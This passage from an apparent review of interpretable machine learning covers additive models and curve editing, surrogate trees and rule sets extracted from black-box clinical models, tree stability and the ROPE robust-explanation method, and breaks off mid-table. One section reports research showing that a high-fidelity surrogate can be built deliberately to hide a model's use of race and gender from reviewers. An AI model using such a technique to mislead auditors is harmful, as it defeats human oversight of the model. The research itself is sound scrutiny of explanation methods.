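A partial dependence curve for a neural network would probably also have shown asthma lowering the risk. The additive model's advantage is that its curves are complete, so a reader who has checked every term has checked the whole model. The curves are also easy to change, because each averages zero over the training patients and deleting one leaves the average score unchanged. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld (2018) suggests instead adding the missing information, such as whether a lung specialist had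 recently seen the patient, and retraining. The asthma curve might then turn upwards without being edited.

### Editing the curves

*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that lets doctors and data scientists edit an additive model's curves on screen. A user can select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it, force it to rise steadily or delete its effect. The program immediately recalculates accuracy for all patients and for those the edit affects. It also lists the features on which the affected patients differ most from everyone else, and records every change so that users can undo it.

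Wang and colleagues demonstrate the program on the pneumonia data. The usage scenario in their paper is hypothetical, with imagined doctors, but the figures come from real models. On this dataset, readability cost nothing in accuracy:

| Model | AUROC in Caruana and colleagues | AUROC in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.845 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.850 |
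| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.853 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | |

The differences show that additive models are no worse, but are too small to show that they are better. Most of the gain over logistic regression seems to come from finer curves. The logistic regression used ranges that medical experts had chosen, such as age bands, and when Caruana and colleagues gave the pairwise model the same ranges, its AUROC fell by about 0.01.

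In the scenario, the doctors first look at age. Predicted risk drops sharply after 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. The drop may be noise, because few patients are that old, or people who reach 100 may be unusually robust. The doctors raise the curve after 100 to the level of patients just under 100. The edit affects 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program and makes the model wrong about two more of them, which lowers accuracy by 0.0004. The doctors also smooth a sudden rise at 86. Finally, they delete the effect of asthma, which changes its score from −0.2 to 0 and raises the predicted odds of death for asthma patients by 22%.

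The team later made the same edits in a real session, which Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe in *Interpretability, Then What?*. A machine learning researcher operated the program during a video call with a physician and two other researchers. The 5,000 patients were a random sample of the training data, so the loss of 0.0004 wasn't measured on new patients.

Accuracy at the original hospitals is a poor measure of whether the asthma edit was right. The edit removes a pattern that is true there, so it should reduce accuracy somewhat. It would help only where asthma patients receive different care, and the researchers did not test the edited model in such a place. Zero is also not the correct value for the asthma term. Physicians believe that asthma raises the risk, but the size of the increase can't be estimated from data in which most asthma patients received intensive care, so someone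 has to supply it from another source.

Deleting one curve may also fix only part of the problem. If an asthma patient also has chronic lung disease, the model still lowers their predicted risk because of the lung disease. If developers instead drop the asthma column and retrain, correlated features can reproduce the same effect, and the pattern becomes harder to recognise.

The 2022 paper also describes a sepsis model for children, fitted to 26,564 patients, with an AUROC of 0.865. A physician found that predicted risk dipped slightly between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine worked, and so treated sepsis too late for the treatment to be counted. The physician flattened the dip and said that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer". But the label was whether a child received treatment for sepsis,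 not whether the child had it. Editing curves can't correct that, and a reader who didn't know how the developers had defined the outcome couldn't detect the problem from the curves.

Experts don't always agree on what to edit. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. The predicted chance of repayment rose as debt went from 0% to 3% of income, so people with no debt looked slightly risky. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway, one to keep the relationship consistently downward and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The program records such edits but can't prevent them.

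### Equally accurate models with different curves

A more basic objection to additive models is that their curves can depend on the fitting algorithm, even when performance is nearly the same. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, fitted additive models to ten datasets with several algorithms. The four best algorithms had average AUROCs between 0.864 and 0.866, but their curves sometimes contradicted each other.

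The COMPAS dataset records whether 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida reoffended. A model made from splines (smooth joined curves) showed a strong effect of race, while a greedy version of the EBM, which always picks the most useful feature next, showed almost none. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.743 and 0.745. A reader who saw only the greedy model might conclude that race played no part, although the model could have picked up the same information through correlated features.

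The choice of algorithm also affected small groups. On census data about income, the greedy version had nearly the same AUROC as the standard EBM (0.928 and 0.930). Its prediction loss, a measure of error, was 5% higher than the standard EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race the census recorded as "other". The greedy version would therefore do worse in a population where that group was larger.

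Smooth curves can also hide faults in the data. Chang and colleagues found that predicted mortality in intensive-care records dropped suddenly at exactly 332 on a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood. Doctors often don't take this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The EBM showed the drop. The spline model couldn't bend sharply enough, so it spread the effect over values from 300 to 600 and underestimated the risk of patients in that range. At a hospital that fills gaps differently, or measures everyone, a value of 332 would no longer indicate a healthier patient.

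The EBM's curve for blood pressure had dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute these to doctors treating patients more aggressively once they pass a round number, much as they do patients with asthma. But one of their experiments weakens this explanation. They replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones, for which they knew the true curves. Even when the true blood-pressure curve was smooth, the tree-based models produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. So at least some of the detail in such curves comes from the algorithm.

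Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based additive models overall, because these models reveal sudden changes that smoother methods miss. In their simulations, though, no algorithm recovered the true curves best in every case, and each tended to do best when the true curves came from a model of its own type.

The usual error bars show how much a curve varies when the same algorithm is trained on different samples, not how much it varies between algorithms. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) likewise addresses how much a prediction would change if researchers retrained the same type of model on new data. A spline model could therefore produce a different curve from an EBM's even when the band around the EBM's curve is narrow.

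Even when equally accurate additive models have different curves, each set describes its own model exactly, so a hospital can still use the curves to see what its own model will do. It would be a mistake to treat them as facts about patients. Like an unstable ranking, the disagreement is also a warning that a model may transfer poorly, and developers can check for it with little extra work by fitting a second model with a different algorithm. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) considers choosing among equally accurate additive models by how well their plots suit the user. That is risky if the plots differ in substance, because the choice also determines how the model behaves in new settings.

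### Should developers build readable models from the start?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of using readable models instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that a simple explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box perfectly, people could use it instead. When an explanation looks strange, readers can't easily tell whether the explanation or the model is wrong. They therefore recommend using a readable model for high-stakes decisions whenever possible.

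Rudin and colleagues' argument depends on readable models being accurate enough, and they deny any general trade-off between accuracy and readability. Many models often fit the same data almost equally well, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is readable. They add that readability improves accuracy in practice, because seeing what a model does helps developers find and fix errors in the data. The heart-rate curve is an example of such a discovery.

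The pneumonia results support additive models, as do the average results across Chang and colleagues' ten datasets. But averages can hide gaps on individual datasets. On the older intensive-care dataset in that study, a random forest had an AUROC of 0.860 and the best additive model 0.835. Pairwise terms, which these additive models lacked, might have closed some of the gap. Even with pairwise terms, an additive model can't represent the risk of a drug that is dangerous only for patients over 80 with kidney failure. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where such complex interactions dominate, but remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets.

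Among readable models, the EBM is a strong choice. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting numbers. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had only a slight advantage.

Comparisons with black boxes have become less favourable. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark that rates methods for tabular data on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten times as often as losing. The EBM scored 1,292 and LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, 1,532. Since then, tabular foundation models have taken the lead. These are neural networks that developers train in advance on a huge number of tables, often synthetic ones. They take a new dataset's labelled rows as input and make predictions without further training. Cheng,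 Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give ratings for 99 entries on 51 datasets, including these:

| Method | Elo rating | Average gap to the best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

The last column shows how much lower the best entry's error is on each dataset, on average. By these ratings, CatBoost would beat the EBM on about 70% of datasets, and TabPFN-3.5 would beat it on about 97%. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that neural networks generally had no advantage on tabular data, but this is no longer true.

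A model that often beats an EBM may do so by only a small margin. If an EBM had an AUROC of 0.85 and the best model reduced its shortfall from 1 by the average 20.6%, that model would score about 0.88. Rockenschaub and colleagues found an average loss of 0.037 when intensive-care models moved to a new hospital. The accuracy that a developer gives up for readability can therefore be smaller than the accuracy lost in such a move. But a readable model can also lose accuracy when it moves, and choosing it is worthwhile only if somebody reads the curves and finds something to fix.

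TabArena also can't show which models transfer best, because it tests them on data from the same source as their training data. Using a pattern like the one with asthma therefore raises a model's score. Cheng and colleagues also report classification results from BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes tests on later periods and unseen groups, but none of the 41 methods compared is an EBM.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, moving to an additive one and then to something more complex, and measuring the gain at each step. This is sensible advice for a hospital's developers, because the gain varies so much between datasets. There is little reason to accept the extra difficulty of checking a black box that improves the AUROC by 0.002, but an improvement of 0.03 might justify it.

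An additive model can also be too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues built a model of hospital readmission with 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. It matched boosted trees, with an AUROC of 0.783. They showed the six largest contributions for each of three patients rather than trying to present the whole model. These local explanations leave thousands of terms unread. Weld adds that curves don't help users who don't understand what the features mean.

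Additive curves make little sense for images, sound and text. The brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, so a doctor reading an X-ray would learn nothing from that pixel's curve. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage on such data and recommend designing networks with readable parts, which they say need not reduce accuracy.

Their argument is also mainly for people who build models. A hospital that has bought a proprietary risk score can't replace the score's inner workings with curves. It could fit an additive model to the score's outputs, but that model would be a surrogate, and the hospital would have to measure its fidelity, as with any other surrogate.

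## Extracting a decision tree or rule set from a black box

A hospital can run a proprietary risk score on as many real or invented patients as it likes, and the resulting scores are enough to train a surrogate. The surrogate is usually a decision tree. A reader starts with the question at the top, such as whether the patient is over 50, follows the branch for that answer to the next question, and continues to a leaf, which gives a prediction. Each question applies only to the patients who reach it, so a tree can show that a feature matters for some patients and not for others, which a ranking of features or an average curve can't.

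### Growing the tree

Trees need a lot of data. If every question divides a group in half, a tree built from 400 patients has only 12 or 13 in each group after five questions, and the choice of a sixth question depends mostly on chance. In the mid-1990s, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik addressed this problem with Trepan, a program that extracts trees from neural networks. Because a network can label any input, Trepan generated extra inputs for groups that had too few real ones. Breiman and Shang's "born-again trees" of 1996 also learn from generated inputs, but their method generates them for the whole population and discards those that don't belong to the group it is about to split, so after five even splits it discards 31 out of every 32.

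Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, avoid this waste by generating inputs directly inside each group. Their algorithm needs only the ability to query the model, and researchers have since extracted rules from language models too. It has six steps:

1. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs. This describes the patients as a set of overlapping clusters, each with an average and a bell-shaped spread for every feature.
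2. Start with a tree that has a single leaf, whose label is the black box's most common output.
3. For each leaf, generate n new patients who meet every condition on the path to it. To do this, pick a cluster in proportion to how often it produces such patients, then draw each feature from the allowed part of its bell curve.
4. Run the black box on the new patients to get their labels.
5. Try every feature and threshold, and calculate how well each one separates the labels. This is the gain.
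6. Split the leaf that offers the largest gain, and repeat from step 3 until the tree reaches a chosen size.

The gain is a fall in Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the labels in a group are:

H(N) = P(N) · (1 − Σ p²)

gain = H(N) − H(left) − H(right)

P(N) is the share of all patients who reach leaf N. The sum runs over the labels, and p is the share of the leaf's patients to whom the black box gives each label.

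Suppose the black box calls 40 of the first 100 generated patients high risk. The impurity is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. One diagnosis code divides the patients into 50 who have it, of whom 35 are high risk, and 50 who don't, of whom 5 are high risk. The two halves contribute

0.5 · (1 − 0.7² − 0.3²) = 0.21 and 0.5 · (1 − 0.1² − 0.9²) = 0.09

so the gain is 0.48 − 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.18. If no other question does better, the tree starts with this code and labels the first group high risk and the second low risk. It now agrees with the black box on 35 + 45 = 80 of the 100 patients, up from 60 with a single leaf.

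The same split in a leaf that only a tenth of patients reach would have a gain of 0.018. The algorithm therefore tends to split large groups first and may never split small ones. This is sensible for describing the model where it was built, but a group that is small there may be large at another hospital.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of generated patients increases, the tree approaches the one that the same procedure would build from unlimited data. Even that tree may not match the black box closely, because a small tree may be too simple to reproduce it. In 12 comparisons, their trees matched the black box better than trees fitted only to the original inputs, but sometimes only slightly. Fidelity, measured by F1 score, was 0.957 compared with 0.945 for a random forest that classifies breast tumours, and 0.900 compared with 0.818 for one trained on prostate cancer data.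 The F1 score combines the share of the model's positive cases that the tree also labels positive with the share of the tree's positive cases that the model also labels positive.

### Trees, rule lists and decision sets

A surrogate can also consist of if-then rules. A rule list puts them in order: if the patient meets the first condition, predict high risk; otherwise, if she meets the second, predict low risk; and so on. The sixth rule applies only to patients who met none of the first five conditions, so a reader has to keep all of them in mind. The rules in a decision set have no order, so a reader can understand each one alone. However, two rules may apply to the same patient and give different predictions, or no rule may apply.

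MUSE, a program from Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, builds decision sets with two levels. The outer level defines groups, such as people who smoke and don't exercise, and the inner rules describe how the black box labels people within each group. MUSE searches for the rules R that maximise

λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + λ₃f₃(R) + λ₄f₄(R) + λ₅f₅(R)

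where the weights λ set the priorities. The five terms reward using fewer conditions, keeping the features that define groups out of the inner rules, avoiding overlap between rules, covering more people and disagreeing less with the black box. In the experiments, the researchers also allowed at most 20 rules and five groups. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so MUSE improves one set step by step, with a guarantee of reaching about a fifth of the best possible score. A user can also choose which features define the groups.

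Lakkaraju and colleagues tested MUSE on a neural network that predicts depression, trained on the records of about 33,000 people. With an average of 10 conditions per rule, its fidelity was about 80%, while the other rule-based methods needed at least 20 conditions per rule to match that. Even 10 conditions make a long rule. The researchers then gave 33 people one of three explanations of the network and asked each person five questions about it. Another 11 people answered the same questions using MUSE rules whose groups matched the question:

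| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| Ordinary decision set | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| MUSE, with groups to suit the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

Bastani and colleagues ran a similar study with 46 graduate students who had a background in machine learning. The students answered questions about a model of diabetes risk more accurately with a 31-node tree than with a much shorter rule list (p = 0.02). When asked which parts of the explanation applied to patients on arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rule list. In a second task, the tree had no significant advantage over a decision set.

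Both studies found rule lists hard to read, but they don't settle whether trees or MUSE are better. Each team tested its own method, and the decision set that Bastani and colleagues used came from an older program, which couldn't handle the diabetes data's 384 features. An outside comparison of fidelity, *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations* (Verma, Puri and colleagues, 2021), limited several methods to 20 rules each and counted every path through a tree as a rule. A plain surrogate tree matched the black box more often than MUSE did on seven of ten datasets, although the paper's own method beat both on most of them.

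In both reading studies, an answer counted as correct if it matched the explanation. Someone could score 100% on a set of rules with 80% fidelity and still be wrong about the model for one patient in five. Bastani and colleagues therefore also compared the correct answers with the black box's behaviour. For the diabetes model, all four answers from the tree were also true of the black box, as were three of the four from the rule list.

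### What the diabetes tree revealed

The diabetes model was a random forest that classified patients as high or low risk from their diagnosis codes, prescriptions and demographics. Bastani and colleagues trained one forest on 578 patients of one health care provider and another on 402 patients of a second, then extracted a tree from each. The first forest performed poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24 against patients' real outcomes. If diabetes was as common among the test patients as in the whole group (11.8%), labelling everyone high risk would have scored 0.21. The trees still demonstrate what a reader can find in an extracted tree.

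The two trees used different codes for high cholesterol, which led the researchers to a difference in how the providers recorded it:

| Diagnosis | First provider | Second provider |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified hyperlipidemia (code 272.4) | 30% | 18% |
| Mixed hyperlipidemia (code 272.2) | 2% | 19% |
| Impaired fasting glucose | 1% | 10% |

The first two rows add up to 32% at one provider and 37% at the other (or less, if some patients have both codes). High cholesterol may therefore be about equally common at both, and doctors at the second provider may use the "mixed" code far more often. Only about 12 of the first provider's patients had the "mixed" code, too few for a forest to learn much from. If the second provider used the first provider's forest, it could miss high cholesterol in up to 19% of patients. Counting codes would also have revealed the difference, but with 384 features it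 helps to know which counts to compare.

The other discovery concerned patients over 50 with high cholesterol. In this group, the first provider's tree checked for a series of diagnoses, including nail fungus, and classified patients with any of them as low risk and the rest as high risk. The second provider's tree had a similar branch that began with chest pain. A physician told the researchers that these diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes and suggested that they indicate that a patient had seen a doctor in the past year. That doctor may have noticed the patient's risk of diabetes and advised them on how to reduce it.

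The records supported this explanation. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous visits had a significantly higher risk of diabetes than those with a single previous visit, although one would expect people who see a doctor to be sicker. The pattern resembles the one that made asthma look protective in the pneumonia data. A provider that used the forest to decide who needs preventive care could withdraw that care from people whose risk is low only because they have been getting it.

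The forest's influence scores, which rank features by how much they contribute to its predictions, did not reveal this effect, and none of the diagnoses in that branch ranked in the top 40. One reason is that the ranking covers all patients, while the effect exists only in one group. The correlation between abdominal pain and high risk was −0.098 among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, but practically zero (+0.008) across all patients. Another likely reason is that several diagnoses indicate a doctor's visit, so the influence is split among them and each has only a small score. The tree avoids both problems because it first separates out the group and then lists the diagnoses together.

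### The cart-pole controller

Bastani and colleagues also extracted a tree from a controller for the cart-pole task, a standard test in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The controller receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. It scored a perfect 200 in simulation.

The extracted tree included questions about the cart's position. Position shouldn't affect how to balance the pole, except perhaps near the ends of the track, since the usual version of the task also ends the run if the cart leaves the track. The researchers attribute this to the simulator, which always started the cart in about the same place. Position and velocity then rose and fell together, so the controller could use either one. They warn that the controller may fail if the cart starts somewhere else.

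The tree also treated left and right differently. In the simulator the pole usually fell to the left first, so the controller had little training on cases where it fell to the right first.

The cart-pole task also shows that trees with similar fidelity scores can behave very differently. An earlier paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), compared two 31-node trees that imitated a controller. The tree built with the paper's algorithm agreed with the controller in 86.8% of test situations, and the one fitted the ordinary way agreed in 83.8%. When each tree drove the cart, the first scored 190 and the second 35.6. The second tree's mistakes presumably came at moments when a wrong push makes the pole fall.

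Bastani and colleagues did not use shifted data to test any of the failures that the diabetes and cart-pole trees suggested. They confirmed that the coding difference and the effect of doctor's visits were present in the records, but they didn't report how the first provider's forest performed on the second provider's patients, or what happened when the cart started elsewhere or the pole fell to the right. The cart-pole test would have been easy, since it only requires changing a setting in a simulator. The doctor's-visit pattern appeared at both providers, so it might have held when the forest was moved from one to the other. It would be more likely to fail at a provider where everyone has a yearly check-up.

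### Tests with known faults

Planting a fault in a model gives firmer evidence, because the researchers know what a reader should find. In their earlier paper, Bastani and colleagues trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included the time until it returned as a feature. Such a model does very well in testing but is useless in practice, because nobody knows that time in advance. They repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data, and the leaked feature appeared in all ten extracted trees and was the first question in six.

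A small extracted tree can leave out a feature that the model uses, if the feature's effect is weak. The same paper describes forests that predict students' grades out of 20, with gender as one of the features. Gender appeared in seven of ten extracted trees. In those seven forests, predictions for male and female students differed by an average of 0.49 points. In the other three, the difference averaged 0.25 points, but their trees left gender out.

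Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used a language model to write the surrogate. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a reversed risk factor or a group whose risk was too low. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could query each model but not look inside it. It audited every model three times without being told which had flaws. Its surrogate equations reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9% for an equation that an analyst had designed. However, its equations had a median of 128 terms, compared with the analyst's 42, and few clinicians would want to read equations that long.

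GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were of the same flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors. However, its instructions had named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a script that the researchers wrote for those three kinds found all 24 flaws. A program could check 1,089 of the audits' reports, and 60% of these failed, mostly because they described real but small steps in risk. About 15% described something that the program couldn't find in the model. Audits of models with no planted flaw listed 17 problems on average.

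Liu and Yang also checked whether patterns in the models held for patients who joined the trial later, at least a mild change of setting. The language model listed 601 relationships in the unflawed models that a doctor wouldn't expect. Only 11% held in the later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. Among those that also held in the training data, the figure rose to 33%, about the same as the 30% for relationships from an ordinary regression analysis. So most of the surprising patterns in these models were noise, even though the surrogates described the models accurately.

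### Why extracted trees change

An extracted tree depends on which inputs the algorithm happens to generate. If two questions have almost the same gain, a new batch of inputs may reverse their order, and a different first question changes everything below it. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest and counted how often two trees had the same question, with the same threshold, in the same place:

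| Generated inputs | Their algorithm | Born-again trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 52% | 22% |
| 20,000 | 67% | 25% |

Even with 20,000 inputs, a third of the questions differed between two trees for a single unchanged model.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, calculate how many inputs a stable split needs. They measure the gap in gain between the two best questions in standard errors, z, which indicates how likely a new batch is to reverse their order. The gap in standard errors grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so

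inputs needed = current inputs · (z needed / current z)²

Suppose that with 1,000 inputs the gap is 0.84 standard errors, which means a 20% chance of a reversal. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a gap of 1.645 standard errors, which takes about 3,800 inputs. When two questions are nearly tied, the number of inputs required can become very large, so the program stops at a limit and accepts whichever question is ahead. Zhou and colleagues suspect that many published trees reflect the particular inputs used to build them more than they reflect the model.

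In *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Lu and Lee (2025) repeat the choice of each important split about 100 times with fresh inputs and keep the most common result. In a simulation, eight of nine splits used the same feature every time, and the ninth did so 97% of the time. This was an easy test because the simulation had only two features to choose from.

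These methods stabilise the tree for one fixed model, but a different model can produce a different tree, even from the same data. Lu and Lee extracted trees from two models of Boston house prices. For a random forest, the most important features were the neighbourhood's social status, the number of rooms and air pollution. For a support vector machine, another black box, crime replaced pollution. Lu and Lee suggest that an estate agent could use whichever tree suits the client's concerns. That may be reasonable for learning about house prices, but a hospital needs the tree for its own model, just as it needs that model's own ranking.

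### Ties between correlated features

Lu and Lee's proof that splits become stable assumes that a single question is best. They consider exact ties rare and harmless, since either question would describe the model equally well. Tied questions do describe the model equally well on the original data, but they may not in a new setting. Suppose a model uses only culture orders at the hospital where doctors order a blood culture for exactly the patients with dangerous vital signs. A tree that splits on vital signs matches the model's predictions perfectly there. A reader would conclude that the model depends on vital signs and should work anywhere, but it will fail at a hospital that cultures everyone on arrival.

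Mismatches like this also occur in less artificial cases. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of turning a random forest into a tree, an equation or a set of rules, using 11 simulations and 67 real datasets. They separately measured how well each result matched the forest's predictions and its choice of features. No method was best at everything. In two of the simulations, the method that picks the forest's most typical tree came closest to the forest's choice of features but was the worst at matching its predictions. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that agreement with a forest's predictions is not enough to explain the forest.

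Whether a tree can identify the right feature depends on how the algorithm generates inputs. A mixture of Gaussians fitted to data from the blood-culture hospital would form one cluster of patients with dangerous vital signs and a culture, and another of patients with neither. It would generate almost no patients with only one of the two, so the two questions would still have the same gain. Lu and Lee instead draw each feature evenly from its whole range, independently of the others. A quarter of the generated patients would have a culture and normal vital signs, and another quarter would have dangerous vital signs and no culture. Asking about cultures would have a gain of 0.5 and asking about vital signs a gain of zero, so the tree would split on cultures, the feature the model uses.

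The drawback of even sampling is that many generated patients could never exist, and parts of the tree may describe only them. In Lu and Lee's tree for the support vector machine, two branches contained no real houses. They advise checking how much real data each branch contains and ignoring the empty ones. If a model is about to be used in a new setting, it is better to check first whether patients there could fall into those branches. At the first hospital, the branch for patients with a culture and normal vital signs is empty. At a hospital that cultures everyone, most patients might belong there.

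## When the explanation itself stops matching the model

In the blood-culture example, a tree matched the model perfectly at one hospital but misled its reader about how the model would behave at the next. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) reduces the problem to an example with two features and proposes ROPE, a method for building surrogates that match the model better when the data change.

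### A perfect surrogate that names the wrong feature

Suppose doctors take two measurements, x₁ and x₂, both centred on zero, and a patient has a disease exactly when x₁ ≥ 0. The black-box model ignores x₁ and predicts disease when x₂ ≥ 0. In the training data the two measurements are equal for every patient, so the model is always right. A surrogate that predicts disease when x₁ ≥ 0 always agrees with the model on these data, so its fidelity is 100%. A reviewer who knows that the disease depends on x₁ would find the surrogate's rule sensible and approve the model.

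At another hospital the two measurements may be less closely related. If each follows a standard bell curve and their correlation is r, then

fidelity = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

To see why, we can picture the patients as a round cloud of points. Each measurement gives a point's position along one of two directions, and the angle θ between these directions satisfies cos θ = r. The measurements have opposite signs only for points in two wedges of angle θ, which together hold θ/π of the cloud. Subtracting this share from 1 gives the formula.

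| Correlation | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0 | 50% |

Fidelity falls fastest as the correlation first drops below 1. A drop in correlation from 1 to 0.99 lowers fidelity by 4.5 percentage points, while a drop from 0.5 to 0.49 lowers it by 0.4 points.

The surrogate's rule is also the true rule for the disease, so the same percentages are also the model's accuracy. When the measurements are unrelated, the model is no more accurate than chance. The disease still depends on x₁ in the same way, so this is a pure covariate shift.

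An explanation's high fidelity on the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that it describes how the model will behave elsewhere. The training data contain no patient with a positive x₁ and a negative x₂, so two rules that differ only on such patients will always have the same fidelity on those data.

### Readers accept the convenient explanation

An algorithm choosing between two equally faithful rules might pick the right one by luck, but someone who wants a model approved can pick the wrong one on purpose. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still hide a model's use of a feature that readers would object to, such as race. They also work out when a surrogate that hides such features is faithful enough to pass. One exists whenever

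d + 2m + a ≤ t

Here d is the share of people on whom the best unrestricted surrogate disagrees with the black box, and m is the share on whom the best model without the objectionable features disagrees with it. The term a is the extra disagreement from also keeping those features out of the surrogate, and t is the most disagreement the reader will tolerate. If, for illustration, d is 5%, m is 3% and a is 1%, the total is 12%, so a vendor could mislead any reader who accepts 88% fidelity. The value of m is small when other features reveal the objectionable one, as a postcode can reveal race.

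Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how readers react to a misleading explanation of a bail model that used race and gender. They altered MUSE, the program that builds two-level decision sets, to leave out race and gender and favour features that readers expect, such as earlier time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model after seeing this explanation than after seeing the model's actual rules. Because the researchers designed the explanation to mislead, the result doesn't show how often ordinary methods produce misleading explanations by accident.

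### How ROPE chooses a surrogate

An ordinary surrogate minimises disagreement with the black box on the training data. ROPE, short for "robust post hoc explanations", minimises disagreement under the worst shift in a chosen set:

minimise over E: the maximum, over δ in Δ, of the average of loss(E(x + δ), B(x + δ))

B is the black box, E is the surrogate, and x + δ is a patient whose measurements have shifted by δ, where Δ is the set of allowed shifts. This minimax objective requires extra queries to the black box, but no outcomes and no data from the new hospital.

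Lakkaraju and colleagues allow shifts that change only a few features, each by a limited amount, because readers often want to know how a prediction responds when a handful of inputs change. To make the calculation easier, they limit the total size of the changes instead of the number of features changed.

In the two-feature example, suppose one measurement may shift by up to 0.5. Adding 0.5 to everyone's x₁ makes the x₁ surrogate disagree with the model for the 19% of patients whose x₁ started between −0.5 and 0. A surrogate that uses x₂ never disagrees with the model. The objective therefore selects x₂, the feature the model uses, even though the two surrogates match the model equally well on the training data.

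In practice, ROPE applies the worst shift for each patient separately, which is easier to compute and never understates the disagreement. Patients with x₁ between 0 and 0.5 then also count toward the error, because subtracting 0.5 from their x₁ causes a disagreement too. This doubles the x₁ surrogate's error to 38%.

If this average error is at most ε for a numerical output such as a risk score, then changing any one feature by an allowed amount changes the outputs of the surrogate and the black box by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average. This follows because the two outputs are within ε of each other on average both before and after the change. Ordinary fidelity gives no such guarantee, since the x₁ surrogate is perfectly faithful but still responds to a feature that the model does not use.

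For a linear surrogate, ROPE uses a technique called adversarial training:

1. Take a patient from the training data.
2. Use the slope of the loss to estimate which allowed shift would increase the disagreement most.
3. Adjust the surrogate's weights to reduce the disagreement at the shifted values.
4. Repeat with another patient.

The slope in the second step depends partly on the black box, so someone who can only query the black box has to estimate the slope from its outputs at nearby inputs. This is difficult for a random forest because its output changes in jumps.

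A decision set has no weights to adjust gradually, so ROPE draws random shifts and counts a rule as wrong for a patient if the black box's label differs from the rule's under any shift. It then searches for a small set of rules that covers many patients with few such errors. To keep a mathematical guarantee on the quality of the search, it uses only the patient's original values to decide whether a rule applies.

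Because of this simplification, the decision-set version can't solve the two-feature example. The conditions x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 hold for exactly the same original patients, so the two rules still get the same score. The method can still favour rules that stay correct when patients change a little.

### Tests in courts, schools and hospitals

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on three datasets, each drawn from two places: 31,000 defendants released on bail by courts in two US states, 19,000 students in two school districts, and 22,000 patients in two California counties. The black boxes predicted new crimes, on-time graduation and diabetes, respectively. The researchers built surrogates of a five-layer neural network using data from one place and measured their fidelity in both.

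The comparison included MUSE and two methods for local explanations, SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a linear model to the black box's behaviour around one prediction. The researchers combined several local explanations from each method into a global one. They also tried ROPE both as a single surrogate and as several, one for each cluster of people. The table gives fidelity in the first place, then in the second:

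| Surrogate | Bail | School | Health | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
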